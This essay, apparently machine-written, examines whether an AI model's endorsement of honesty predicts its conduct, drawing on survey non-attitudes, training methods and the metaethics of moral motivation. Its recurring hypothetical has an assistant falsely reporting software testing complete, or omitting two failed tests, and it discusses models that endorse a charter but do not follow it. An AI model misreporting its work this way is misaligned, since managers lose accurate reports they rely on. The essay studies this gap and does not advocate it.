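# From endorsing a principle to acting on it: the empirical premises the inference needs

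## The missing steps between endorsing a principle and following it

An agent endorses a principle when it accepts the principle as one it ought to follow. It conforms to the principle when its behaviour fits the principle, whatever the cause. People constantly infer conformity from endorsement, mostly without noticing. For example, a voter who hears a candidate condemn bribery expects that candidate not to take bribes in office. The same inference now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence. Assistants built on language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from enormous quantities of it, can discuss ethics fluently and at length. When an assistant explains, with good reasons, that deceiving people is wrong, people are tempted to conclude that it will be honest.

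Anthropic, which develops the assistant Claude, publishes a constitution setting out the values and rules it wants the model to hold. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) suggests that values others merely impose on us are likely to be brittle, while values that are "genuinely held—understood, examined, and endorsed—are more robust". That may well be true, but it is a claim about how endorsement affects behaviour, and the passage supports it only by analogy with people.

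Stated baldly, the inference runs:

> The assistant endorses the principle "do not deceive the people you work for".
>
> Therefore, the assistant will not deceive the people it works for.

As it stands, the argument is invalid, because the premise can be true while the conclusion is false. Suppose a manager asks the assistant to test a piece of software and report back. Two of the forty tests fail, and the assistant writes that testing is complete and the product is ready to ship. It may accept throughout that it ought not to deceive the manager. This is no more contradictory than a smoker who thinks he ought to stop but still smokes. The premise is about what an agent thinks it ought to do, and the conclusion is a prediction about what it will do, which does not follow by logic alone.

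Someone who draws the inference could reply that endorsement is evidence of future conduct rather than proof. The strength of that evidence still depends on the premises the short argument leaves out, which are empirical claims about how the agent works. Before stating them, we need to settle what "endorses" means in the premise, since it has at least three meanings and the inference is much safer on some than on others.

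### Saying, believing and being committed

Sometimes "the assistant endorses honesty" refers to endorsement as a statement, meaning only that the assistant says it accepts honesty as a principle. For example, it says no when asked whether it should deceive the people it works for. When we don't know whether an agent is sincere, "profession" is the better word. An agent professes a principle when it says it accepts the principle, whether or not it does.

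In a second sense, an assistant endorses a principle if it believes it. We would expect an assistant that believes deception is wrong to do more than say so when asked. It would criticise a deceptive salesman in a story, notice when a proposed exception would cover almost everything the rule forbids, and give much the same verdict when a user describes a deception without using the word "deceive". Whether language models have beliefs in the full sense is disputed, but here "belief" need only mean a stable internal state that corresponds to the principle and shapes many different outputs.

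A settled commitment requires more than belief. A man can believe that drinking is bad for him and still reconsider every evening whether to drink. If he has given it up, he treats the question as closed, which partly means that he is disposed to refuse when offered a drink. Likewise, an assistant with a settled commitment to honesty would not reconsider whether to be honest each time a lie would be convenient.

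Ordinary usage and careful writing both shift among the three. When Askell and colleagues hope that Claude will, on reflection, endorse the constitution's core values, they seem to mean belief that has survived examination. Elsewhere they suggest that Claude's "ongoing commitment" to safety and ethics may be partly a matter of its own choice and self-interpretation, which is much closer to resolve.

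The more demanding the sense of endorsement, the better it predicts conduct and the harder it is to establish. If endorsement means commitment, and commitment includes the disposition to comply, then endorsers comply almost by definition. But the best evidence that an assistant endorses honesty in this sense would be its conduct when deception is advantageous, which is what we wanted to predict. If endorsement means only assent, we can establish it quickly by asking, but it tells us little, because an assistant that will deceive can give the same approved answer as one that won't. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) describes two models that endorse a written charter at roughly equal rates in conversation but follow it at very different rates. Belief, which falls between assent and commitment, is harder to establish than assent and predicts more, but a believer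 can still fail to act.

"Endorses" can mean that a model says it agrees with a principle or that it acts on the principle. A common mistake is to collect evidence for the first meaning and conclude the second. For example, an auditor asks the model a question about lying, records a good answer, and reports that the model "is committed to honesty". Each step sounds reasonable, and using one word for both meanings hides the gap between them.

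To its credit, Anthropic does not rely on this inference. The constitution warns that some of the intended values may fail to take hold and that Claude's behaviour may not match the document. Askell and colleagues also write that they do not want Claude's safety to depend on Claude accepting their reasons for it. They concede that Anthropic may be restricting a trustworthy model in ways it would regret if it could verify that the model is trustworthy. One would expect these caveats from a developer that can easily get a model to say it endorses a principle but has no good way to test whether the model is committed to it.

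### Assent with no attitude behind it

So far the worry has been that an agent might say one thing and believe another. But the agent might also have no settled view, and its assent to an abstract principle may be an answer it made up when asked.

The classic evidence comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who studied a panel of American voters asked the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. *Nonattitudes* (Smith, 1981), a review of the debate that followed, reports that the correlations between a person's answers two years apart were only about 0.3 to 0.5. Converse rejected the explanation that people had changed their minds, for three reasons. The overall totals barely moved, so changes in opposite directions would have had to cancel out almost perfectly. Answers four years apart typically agreed as well as answers two years apart, whereas gradual changes of mind should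 accumulate. And a rival model, which attributed the switching to measurement error and assumed no real change of opinion, described the data better.

In this rival model, Converse divided the public into people with firm, unchanging opinions and people who have no opinion but answer more or less at random, because they want to be helpful or don't want to look ignorant. He called the second group's answers non-attitudes. If the model is right, anyone who switched sides between 1956 and 1958 must belong to the random group, so their 1958 answer should not help predict their 1960 answer. This prediction was almost perfectly right for a question about the government's role in electric power and housing, and fairly close for the other questions.

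Several critics interpreted the same figures differently. The political scientist Christopher Achen reanalysed the panel and blamed vague questions, which will draw varying answers even from someone whose attitude is steady. Smith accepts that faulty questions add noise but doubts that they account for everything, and he cites evidence from outside the panel. When interviewers explicitly offer "don't know" as an answer, the share choosing it typically rises by 20 to 25 percentage points. In a 1978 survey experiment that asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative, it rose from 4.7 to 22.4 per cent. So many people will give an opinion if the interviewer seems to expect one, but will choose "don't know" if it is offered. Smith also finds Converse's division too clean. Weak feelings, confused thoughts and honest reactions formed on the spot fall between a considered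 view and a random answer, and it is unclear where non-attitudes stop.

None of these studies asked about honesty, and most people surely have some attitude to being lied to. But the abstract principle leaves many cases undecided. An agent that agrees with "do not deceive the people you work for" may never have considered whether choosing a flattering chart or staying silent about a failed test counts as deception. It may have no view on those cases until somebody asks, and its view may then depend on how they ask.

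*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the human judgements that developers use to train models, lists four marks that distinguish a genuine preference from an answer made up for the occasion: it is stable over time, survives rewording, coheres with related attitudes, and predicts actual choices. These tests are sensible for people but less helpful for an assistant. A developer can train a model to give the same answer to every wording of a question about lying, so stability across days and phrasings may reflect only that training. Predicting choices is the most informative test, but if we use it to establish that an endorsement is genuine, we cannot then cite the endorsement as our reason for expecting those choices.

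### Five bridging premises

In its easiest sense, endorsing a principle is making a statement. Five further claims are enough to get from that statement to the prediction that the endorser will follow the principle. We can call them bridging premises because they link endorsement to conformity.

1. **Possession.** The assistant holds the principle and does not merely profess it.
2. **Motivation.** Holding the principle gives it some motive to comply.
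3. **Recognition.** It sees that the case in front of it falls under the principle.
4. **Priority.** The motive to comply beats the rival motives, and the assistant is able to carry out the act.
5. **Persistence.** All of this still holds at the time and in the place where the assistant acts.

If these premises are true, the agent will follow the principle, because at the moment of action it holds the principle, cares about it, sees that it applies, puts it first and can do what it requires. Each premise can also fail on its own, and the software report includes an example of each failure.

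The assistant does not possess the principle if it has learned only which sentences belong after a question about lying. It then writes "I would never mislead you" because helpful assistants in its training text write such things. Nothing else it does depends on the principle, so the principle won't stop it from making the false report when the two tests fail.

In a failure of motivation, the assistant sincerely judges that the report would deceive the manager and that it ought not to send it, but this judgement affects only what it writes about ethics, not what it puts in reports. Philosophers called motivational internalists deny that this is possible, because they hold that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motive to do it.

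An agent with excellent values can still fail to recognize that a principle applies. Suppose the assistant takes deception to mean asserting something false. It writes "thirty-eight tests passed", which is true, but leaves out the two that failed and does not recognize the omission as deception. It might well agree that misleading omissions are deceptive if the manager asked, but it did not consider the question while writing the summary.

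The priority premise has two halves. An assistant may see that the report is deceptive and have some motive against sending it, while a stronger pull towards finishing the task, or towards pleasing a manager who is impatient for good news, wins. Or the honest motive may win and the assistant may be unable to act on it. Suppose that the manager asks how it reached its conclusion and it sincerely tries to answer, but its account of its own working is unreliable. The manager ends up with a false picture in spite of the effort. (One could argue that an honest mistake is not deception. The principle as the manager understands it probably covers both, and a prediction about what the manager will come to believe certainly has to.)

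The final premise is persistence, meaning that the other premises still hold when the assistant acts. The assistant gave its good answer about honesty in a short conversation in March. It writes the report in June, after the developer has trained it further, and six hours into an automated job with no person in the exchange. Every other premise may have been true in March, but the prediction about the report needs them to be true in June.

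Psychologists have long divided moral action into similar stages. The best-known scheme is the American psychologist James Rest's Four Component Model. *Assessing Ethical Skills* (2021) explains that, in this model, moral behaviour is a set of responses to the features of particular situations. The model's components are sensitivity (reading the situation), judgement (working out what is right), motivation (putting moral values above others) and character (having the strength and skill to follow through). Rest's sensitivity corresponds to the recognition premise, and the priority premise covers most of his motivation and character. The five premises differ from his model mainly at the beginning and end. Rest was describing how a person produces a moral act, so he had less need to ask whether a professed principle is really held, or whether a disposition observed in one setting survives in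 another. Both questions are pressing for an assistant, because anyone can interview it but few people can watch it work.

*Phronesis and the knowledge-action gap in moral psychology and moral education* reviews two proposals that each try to close the gap between moral knowledge and moral action with a single ingredient, moral identity in one case and moral emotion in the other. It then turns to phronesis, Aristotle's practical wisdom, which has several parts. The five failures above suggest why one ingredient will probably not be enough. To avoid deceiving people, for example, an agent has to both notice that it is deceiving them and care about it. Anthropic's constitution likewise attributes most foreseeable cases of unsafe or unhelpful behaviour to harmful values, limited knowledge, or a lack of the wisdom needed to turn good values and knowledge into good actions.

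### How much is lost along the way

A little arithmetic shows how the premises combine. Let q be the probability that all five hold, given that the agent endorses the principle in the statement sense. It is the product of five conditional probabilities: that of possession given endorsement, that of motivation given endorsement and possession, and so on down the list. When all five hold, the agent conforms. When at least one fails, it may still conform for some other reason. Perhaps all forty tests passed and there was nothing to hide, or the manager checks the logs and the assistant expects to be caught. Let b be the rate of conformity from such other causes. Adding the two ways of conforming gives

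Pr(conform | endorse) = q + (1 − q)b.

The values in the table are made up and only illustrate how moderately reliable links combine. The rate b is 0.60.

| Premise | Probability, given those above it | Running product | Pr(conform) if this premise alone were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| Motivation | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Recognition | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Priority | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
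| Persistence | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.83 |

The product of the five figures, q, is about 0.52, so the full chain holds only about half the time, even though no single figure looks alarming. The probability of conformity is then 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.60, or about 0.81. The last column shows the gain from making one premise certain while leaving the others unchanged. Making sincerity certain raises the probability of conformity from 0.81 to 0.82. This is the smallest gain of the five, so on these figures a developer who worries only about the assistant's sincerity is working on the premise that matters least to the result.

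The 0.81 figure is meaningful only in comparison with the conformity rate of agents that do not endorse the principle. If they conform at the same background rate b, they conform 60 per cent of the time, and endorsement adds 21 percentage points. In general the difference is q(1 − b), so it shrinks as b grows. If b were 0.95, because deception rarely brought any benefit or detection was nearly certain, endorsers would conform about 98 per cent of the time and other agents 95 per cent. Endorsement may therefore explain very little of an impressive record of honesty among endorsers. The comparison also assumes that b is the same for both groups, which may be false. When an endorser's chain breaks at recognition, the case is almost by definition one where deception is hard to spot, and the endorser's chance of being honest by luck could be well below the average agent's.

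We usually care about more than one occasion. Suppose the assistant writes twenty reports, each with a 0.81 chance of being honest. We should expect nearly four to be deceptive, and the chance that all twenty are honest seems to be 0.81 to the twentieth power, or about 1.5 per cent. By that reckoning, an apparently sincere endorsement of a principle gives almost no assurance that the assistant will follow it every time.

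The expected number of failures is right, but the 1.5 per cent is probably wrong, because it treats the twenty occasions as independent. The causes of failure carry over from one report to the next. An assistant that merely professes honesty will do so in every report, and one that does not count omissions as deception will miss them each time. In the extreme case where, for each assistant, the five premises either all hold on every occasion or never all hold at once, while the other causes of conformity vary at random between occasions, 52 per cent of endorsing assistants have no failures, nearly all the rest have at least one, and the average rate of conformity is still 0.81. If the other causes are just as fixed, so that some assistants always conform and the rest never do, the share with no failures rises to 81 per cent. The same single-occasion figure is therefore compatible with both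 1.5 per cent and 81 per cent, and anyone who wants to rely on an assistant over a long period needs to know which is closer to the true share.

When occasions are dependent, an assistant's record helps us predict its next report. In the case where the chain is fixed and the other causes are not, a single deceptive report shows that the chain is broken for this assistant, and our estimate of the probability that the next report is honest drops from 0.81 to 0.60. After five honest reports in a row, the probability that the chain is intact rises from 0.52 to about 0.93, and the estimate for the next report rises to about 0.97. The five reports justify that confidence only while the new occasions resemble the old ones. If the sixth report is the first in which the assistant must give something up to be honest, we can infer little from the five easy ones about whether it gives honesty priority.

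### Do endorsers conform more, or does endorsement make them conform?

The comparison between 0.81 and 0.60 addresses the predictive question of whether agents that endorse the principle conform to it more often than agents that do not. A separate, causal question is whether bringing an agent to endorse the principle would make it conform more than it otherwise would have. The predictive answer is enough for a customer choosing between two assistants, but a developer deciding whether to spend money on teaching an assistant to endorse honesty needs the causal one.

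Endorsing a principle can predict following it without having any effect on whether it is followed. Suppose half of a large group of assistants learned from many examples of honest reports and half did not. In the first half, 90 per cent of reports are honest, and 90 per cent of the assistants endorse honesty when asked, because the examples encouraged that too. In the second half, 50 per cent of reports are honest and 30 per cent of the assistants endorse honesty. Suppose also that within each half, endorsers and non-endorsers behave exactly alike, so endorsement has no effect on behaviour. When the two halves are pooled, 80 per cent of endorsers' reports are still honest, compared with 55 per cent of non-endorsers'. A survey would find that endorsement predicts honesty very well, but a developer who responded by training assistants to say they value honesty would not make their reports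 any more honest.

The opposite error, missing a real effect of endorsement, is also possible. If every assistant endorses honesty, there is no comparison group for testing whether endorsement predicts behavior, so a survey cannot detect an effect of any size. Current assistants may be close to unanimous. *Claude's Constitution*, a set of third-party notes on the Anthropic document of the same name, reports that all the Claude models whose views it covers consistently endorse honesty. This evidence is second-hand and concerns only what the models say, but it would be surprising if commercial assistants said anything else.

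Even if endorsing a principle predicts holding it, training an assistant to endorse the principle may not cause the assistant to hold it. Suppose that, among assistants not specially trained to talk about honesty, 95 per cent of those that profess it really hold it. If a developer trains assistants directly to profess honesty, that figure may not stay at 95 per cent, because they may learn to say the right words without coming to hold the principle. Endorsement that a developer deliberately produces can therefore be weaker evidence of holding a principle than endorsement that appears without such training.

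An experiment could cleanly settle whether endorsing a principle causes an agent to follow it. The experimenter would start with two copies of one agent, bring only one of them to endorse the principle, and compare what they do. Language models are better subjects for this than people because developers can copy a model exactly, which is impossible with a person. What counts as bringing a model to endorse a principle depends on how models learn.

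### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting base model can continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. Midtraining comes next, before the training that produces an assistant, and usually continues the same prediction task on a more selected body of text. Baines and colleagues call this "alignment midtraining" when the documents convey facts, rules or motivations that should influence the model's later behaviour. These documents are often synthetic, meaning that another model wrote them. They might be articles, memos or stories about an assistant that never deceives its users. Training on such documents is called synthetic document training, and *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes its own midtraining as mechanically equivalent to it.

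In supervised fine-tuning, the developer shows the model example responses, usually conversations, and the model learns to imitate them. This differs from training on synthetic documents in both format and purpose. In one set of experiments, Anthropic first trained models on synthetic documents and then on a small set of conversations, which were intended only to accustom the model to conversation and not to teach it any particular behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, something scores them, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In the most familiar version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer uses those predictions to train the assistant. Non-attitudes are a problem here too, since the people may have had no settled preference to report. When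 Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters from collections of such judgements, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

Endorsement training is any training that aims to make a model know, accept, state or reason from a principle, rather than rewarding the conduct itself. It can take place at any of these stages. Training on a memo that explains why deception is wrong counts, as does training on an example conversation in which the assistant defends honesty, but rewarding the model for each accurate test report does not. In practice developers mix the two. In Anthropic's early method, Constitutional AI, a model criticised and revised its own responses using written principles. Anthropic says it then used reinforcement learning in which an AI's judgements, based on the same principles, replaced human ones. For the current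 constitution, Anthropic says that Claude itself generates several kinds of training data, including data that helps it learn and understand the document, responses that accord with the document's values, and rankings of possible responses. A model trained on all of this has been taught the principle and has also practised the conduct, so if it then reports the two failed tests, we can't tell from its honesty which kind of training was responsible.

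## Does judging an act right give a motive to do it?

Of the five bridging premises, motivation is the one that many philosophers would say is not empirical. Motivational internalists think that a moral judgement necessarily brings a motive with it, so an assistant that believed it ought not to deceive people but had no inclination to avoid deceiving them would be conceptually impossible. If they are right, once we know that an agent has a principle, we don't need to ask separately whether the principle motivates it. Externalists think such an agent is possible. They agree that moral judgements motivate most people most of the time, but they attribute this to further facts about people, such as sympathy or a wish to be good.

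The dispute is about endorsing a principle in the sense of believing it, since nobody thinks that just saying one accepts a principle guarantees a motive. Specialists are almost evenly divided. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Among those working in metaethics (the study of what moral judgements are and whether any are true), about 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45 per cent externalism.

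### The Humean argument

Much of the interest in internalism comes from an argument that draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher:

> Anyone who sincerely judges an act right necessarily has some motive to do it. Beliefs alone neither motivate anyone nor produce anything that does. Therefore, moral judgements are not mere beliefs.

Noncognitivists accept the conclusion. They think that someone who calls a lie wrong is expressing disapproval or a similar attitude, not describing a fact about the lie. Disapproval is already a motive, which explains why the judgement motivates her. Philosophers who think moral judgements are beliefs, which can be true or false, must reject some part of the argument. Externalists deny that moral judgements necessarily motivate. Finlay (2012) explains in *Metaethics* that others reject the Humean claim about belief. They hold either that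 beliefs sometimes motivate by themselves or that a moral judgement is a special attitude with features of both belief and desire.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) sorts the main positions by what they deny, roughly as follows.

| Position | Do moral judgements necessarily motivate? | Can beliefs motivate without a prior desire? | Are moral judgements beliefs? |
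|---|---|---|---|
| Noncognitivists | Yes | No | No |
| Humean externalists, such as Peter Railton | No | No | Yes |
| Anti-Humean internalists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Russ Shafer-Landau | No | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Smith | Yes, in rational people | No, with refinements | Yes |

Smith tries to keep refined versions of both premises while treating moral judgements as beliefs. He thinks judging an act right is believing that we would want ourselves to do it if we were fully rational. Someone who believes this and still has no desire to do the act is irrational by her own standards, so in a rational person the desire comes with the belief.

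The most sophisticated argument for the Humean premise relies on what philosophers call direction of fit. A belief is supposed to match the world, and a desire is supposed to get the world to match it. If the manager believes that all forty tests passed, the news that two failed counts against her belief. If she only wants all forty to pass, the same news gives her no reason to stop wanting it. Humeans infer that no single state can be both a belief and a desire. Margaret Little, an anti-Humean, replies that a single state could be a belief in one proposition and a desire that another be true. A virtuous person could believe that honesty ought to be promoted and, in the same state of mind, desire that people be honest.

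Observation has not settled the matter either. People who resist temptation usually explain that they thought the act was wrong and seldom mention a desire. Humeans answer that we are bad at reporting our own motives. A review of the neuroscience by Timothy Schroeder, Adina Roskies and Shaun Nichols found that desire-based theories fit the known physiology of motivation better than theories on which belief alone controls moral behaviour. May (2012), in *Moral judgment and motivation*, points out that many anti-Humeans already accept that a desire comes before any normal action, but think the desire can result from a judgement about what one ought to do. Refuting them would require showing that the desire always comes before the judgement.

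If the Humeans are right, a developer cannot give an assistant a motive to avoid deceiving people just by convincing it that deception is wrong. The assistant would also need something that works like a desire, such as a concern for the people it reports to or a general concern to do what it judges right. The belief alone might be enough if the anti-Humeans are right.

### When a judgement changes

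Michael Smith's best-known argument for internalism, from his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*, starts with people who change their minds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, Jones thinks abortion is wrong and joins protests outside a clinic. Thomson then persuades her that it is permissible. We would expect Jones to stop protesting, at least if she is good, strong-willed and not depressed or apathetic. In people like her, motives reliably change when moral judgements do.

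Internalists can easily explain why Jones's motives change with her judgement, since they hold that the new judgement brings its own motive. Externalists need something else in Jones that makes her motives follow her judgements, whatever she comes to think is right. Her particular concerns, such as concern for the unborn, can't explain this, because they might still move her to act on her old view after she has changed her mind. Smith thinks the only remaining explanation is a desire to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be. He objects that this misdescribes good people, who care about justice, equality and their friends for their own sake. Someone who helped a friend only because helping was right, and because she wanted to do whatever was right, would have what Smith calls "a fetish or moral vice".

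Externalists have answered this in two ways. David Copp points out that someone who wants to do what is right can also care directly about her friends. He adds that the externalist need not appeal to a general desire for rightness. A good person might instead be disposed to want to do each act as soon as she judges it right.

In a 1999 paper, Sigrún Svavarsdóttir defends something close to the view Smith finds objectionable. She thinks good people do have a desire to be moral, which leads them from judging that they ought to do something to wanting to do it. They need not think "this is the right thing to do" while they act. The resulting concern can also become independent of the desire to be moral. A new employee might at first stop slanting her reports only because she thinks she ought to, but after a year care directly about whether her readers know the truth.

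These replies seem to me to defeat the charge of fetishism. Concern for rightness as such can even be useful when direct concerns mislead. If a colleague I am fond of asks me to hide his mistake, my direct concern for him inclines me to do the wrong thing. Smith is still right that the tracking needs an explanation, but internalism isn't the only one.

The argument also suggests checking whether an assistant's conduct changes when its verdicts do. Suppose a user persuades it that leaving out failed tests is deceptive, and its later reports include them. Something in the assistant then connects its verdicts to its conduct, and the manager can rely on that connection without knowing whether it is part of the judgement itself. Suppose instead that the later reports still leave out the failures, though the assistant can see that the new verdict applies to them. An internalist may suspect that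 it was never sincerely persuaded, and an externalist may say that it was persuaded and didn't care, but either way the manager still gets reports that omit failed tests.

### The amoralist

Externalists such as David Brink defend the possibility of an amoralist, a person who sincerely makes moral judgements and is wholly unmoved by them. An amoralist differs from an ordinary wrongdoer, who may feel some reluctance and do the wrong thing anyway. We seem able to imagine amoralists easily. When a sceptic asks "Why be moral?", we usually take him to understand what morality requires and to be asking why he should care. If internalism were true, it is hard to see what he could be asking.

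Svavarsdóttir's version of the amoralist is a man named Patrick. As Wallace (2001) describes the case in his commentary on her paper, Patrick seems good at moral thinking but shows no tendency to care whether his behaviour complies with the conclusions he accepts. Svavarsdóttir asks us to treat this as observable behaviour that needs explaining. Patrick might be insincere, he might have a moral motive too weak ever to show itself, or he might mean what he says and not care. Internalists rule out the last explanation before looking at the evidence, and Svavarsdóttir argues that they therefore owe us a reason for excluding it other than internalism itself, which is in dispute. Wallace finds this persuasive, though he is sympathetic to a form of internalism.

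Another commentator in the Brown Electronic Article Review Service, which also published Wallace's piece, thinks Svavarsdóttir claims too much for her own alternative. People vary in how strongly the same judgement moves them, which shows that something besides the judgement affects their motivation, but it need not be a desire to be moral.

Internalists usually reply that Patrick isn't really making moral judgements. R. M. Hare suggested that such people use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, meaning only that an act is what other people call wrong. The reply fits a criminal who wants a shorter sentence and so tells the court he did "wrong". It fits less well when a woman who has worked for the sick and poor for twenty years decides she has done enough and loses all motivation, but still believes she ought to continue. She understands moral words as well as she ever did, and she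 seems to mean them.

Ordinary usage gives internalism some support. In a study discussed by the philosopher Jesse Prinz, participants read about a man who says smoking marijuana is wrong, but smokes it without guilt and doesn't disapprove of others who do. Most concluded that he doesn't really think it is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is evidence of how people attribute moral beliefs, and does not settle what moral beliefs essentially are.

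In the earlier illustration, the probability of possessing the principle was 0.95 and the probability of motivation, given possession, was 0.90. An internalist has to say that the tenth of those possessors who seemed to lack a motive never held the principle at all. The probability of possession then falls to 0.855 and the probability of motivation, given possession, rises to 1. The product is unchanged, so the predicted rate of honest reports is too. Internalism makes the motivation premise certain only by making the possession premise harder to satisfy, and the manager still has to find out which assistants have the motive.

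On Brink's externalist view, moral motivation can be widespread and predictable without being necessary, because it may rest on deep features of human psychology such as sympathy. That would explain why people's moral judgements predict their motives so well, but it gives us no reason to expect the same of a machine that may lack sympathy. To infer the assistant's motives from its moral judgements, we would have to show that it has sympathy or a substitute for it.

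### Internalism with conditions attached

Cases like Patrick's and the aid worker's have led many internalists to adopt a weaker claim. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, states the unconditional version as the claim that if an agent sincerely judges an option to be the best available, then as a matter of conceptual necessity she has some motive to take it. He describes a powerful counterargument that practical irrationality can completely destroy an agent's moral motivation while leaving her grasp of morality intact. Severe depression seems to be such a case.

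Conditional internalists therefore claim that the link holds only in agents of a certain sort. Smith requires that they be practically rational, and James Dreier that they be psychologically normal. Depression and apathy then stop being counterexamples, but the inference to the assistant's motives needs an additional premise:

> Any rational agent that judges that it ought not to deceive people has some motive not to. The assistant judges that it ought not to deceive people, and it is rational in the required sense. Therefore, the assistant has some motive not to deceive people.

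Even if the opening line is a conceptual truth, whether the assistant is rational in the required sense is an empirical question. "Rational" must mean more than good at reasoning here, since a high score on a mathematics test would not show that the assistant is rational in this sense. If it means "disposed to want what one judges one ought to do", then checking whether the assistant is rational requires checking whether its judgements motivate it, which is the question we began with. "Psychologically normal" has a clearer meaning for people, but nobody has said what the corresponding standard for language models would be.

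Wallace himself thinks that agents necessarily have moral motives to the extent that they deliberate correctly and are otherwise practically rational. Patrick could still be unmoved in two ways. He might accept that morality gives him reasons to act but fail to respond to them, perhaps because he is depressed, in which case he is irrational. Or he might accept that an act is morally required but deny that this counts in favour of his doing it, and then he need not be irrational. An assistant could be unmoved in the second way. It could judge correctly that a misleading report is morally wrong without treating the wrongness as a reason to write something else, much as an anthropologist can judge correctly that an act breaks a taboo without treating that as a reason to avoid it.

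Other internalists, called "deferred" internalists, say that a moral judgement need not itself motivate but must be connected to some judgements that do. The aid worker's judgement meets this condition because her earlier judgements motivated her. Jon Tresan has explored a communal form of the view, on which a belief counts as moral only if beliefs with that content motivate people in the believer's community. If an assistant counts as a member of the community whose language it learned, its belief that deception is wrong could be a moral belief even if that belief never motivated the assistant.

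### Weakness of will

If strong, unconditional internalism is true, an assistant that judges it ought to mention the two failed tests has some motive to mention them, but that motive may be of any strength above zero. J. L. Mackie attributed to Plato the much stronger view that anyone who knows the good will pursue it, whatever else he wants. Contemporary philosophers have uniformly rejected that view and allow that other desires can outweigh a moral motive. Wallace notes that internalists are even willing to suppose that Patrick has a moral motive too small for anyone to detect. Such a motive would satisfy internalism but would hardly ever change what Patrick does.

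To predict conduct from judgement alone, we would need a link between judging an act better and wanting it more. Donald Davidson's 1970 essay "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" shows what is wrong with assuming one. Davidson begins with three claims, each of which looks plausible:

- If someone judges that it would be better to do A than B, he wants to do A more than he wants to do B.
- If someone wants to do A more than B and believes he is free to do either, he will intentionally do A if he intentionally does either.
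- People sometimes intentionally do B while believing that they are free to do A and judging that A would be better.

Together, these claims seem inconsistent. If people want most what they judge best, and do what they want most, then nobody freely and knowingly acts against his own judgement. But a smoker who thinks he ought to stop seems to act against his judgement several times a day.

Davidson tried to keep all three claims by distinguishing two kinds of judgement. The smoker judges that, in the light of everything he has considered, stopping would be better, but his action expresses an unconditional judgement that smoking this cigarette is better. These judgements don't contradict each other, because only the first is relative to a set of reasons. The smoker is still irrational, because he ought to base his unconditional judgement on all the reasons he has, and he hasn't.

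An assistant could likewise conclude in its written reasoning that, everything considered, it ought to report the failures, and then send the manager a summary that omits them. On Davidson's account, the written conclusion was sincere but was never the judgement the assistant acted on. I find it more natural to say that some smokers judge without qualification that they ought not to light the next cigarette, and light it anyway. If so, the claim that people always want most what they judge best is false. Both accounts allow for an agent that sincerely believes it ought to be honest and still freely deceives the manager.

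### Patients with damage to the frontal lobes

Some philosophers think that amoralists actually exist. Adults who suffer damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, often do well on standard tests of intelligence and reasoning, and they answer moral questions much as other people do. But they have great difficulty following social norms in their own lives. Adina Roskies argued in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?* (2003) that these patients have moral beliefs without the corresponding motives. Part of her evidence for the missing motives is that emotionally charged stimuli don't change the patients' skin conductance, a measure of sweating, as they do in most people.

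Roskies argues that if internalists say moral judgement motivates rational agents, and "rational" means wanting to do what one judges best, their claim is true by definition and we learn nothing specific to morality from it. If they instead make a substantive claim about everyone who has moral beliefs, the patients are, in her view, counterexamples.

Her critics have tried most of the available replies. Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine argue that the patients lack moral concepts, or use moral words only in inverted commas, or are motivated after all. Michael Cholbi accepts that the patients understand the concepts and reason normally, but doubts that they hold the relevant moral beliefs. He suggests that they might be reasoning from suppositions they don't believe.

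Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies to Cholbi that a patient who accepted only conditionals, such as "if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them", could not answer "Is it wrong to sell people?". He would also need a view about whether enslaving people is wrong. The patients do answer such questions, and they give the usual answers. Roskies adds that we shouldn't disqualify their beliefs on the ground that believers characteristically act on what they believe. If "characteristically" means always, the objection assumes internalism, and if it means usually, the patients may be exceptions.

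She also proposes that people need the ventromedial cortex to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them. In her model, damage in adulthood cuts the route by which moral thinking normally activates the brain's emotional and motivational systems. She compares the patients to people with hippocampal damage, who struggle to form new memories but keep many old ones. The model would explain why children with early damage to the region fail to learn moral concepts, while patients whose damage came in adulthood keep theirs.

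I think Roskies wins the argument about belief, but her evidence about motive is weaker. A flat skin response shows reduced emotional arousal, but it doesn't rule out a slight motivation, which is all internalism requires. *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths* (2017) disputes her use of the neuropsychological evidence.

The patients also make poor decisions in many areas unrelated to morality, so the damage may disrupt action on judgements of every kind. Those injured as adults are not typically violent, but either their moral judgements or just their old habits may be restraining them. Roskies herself wrote in 2007 that the evidence was inconclusive because nobody had run the best-designed tests.

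### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a group of traits that includes superficial charm, guiltlessness, dishonesty, lack of empathy and poor impulse control. People with high levels of these traits are more likely to commit crimes and otherwise behave badly. If they make much the same moral judgments as others but don't care, they look like amoralists, whom internalists have to explain, but there is no such problem if they don't understand morality.

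*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The studies used two kinds of task. In sacrificial dilemmas, participants decide whether to harm one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a bridge to stop a runaway train. In tests of moral reasoning, they usually rank the considerations that bear on a question such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife.

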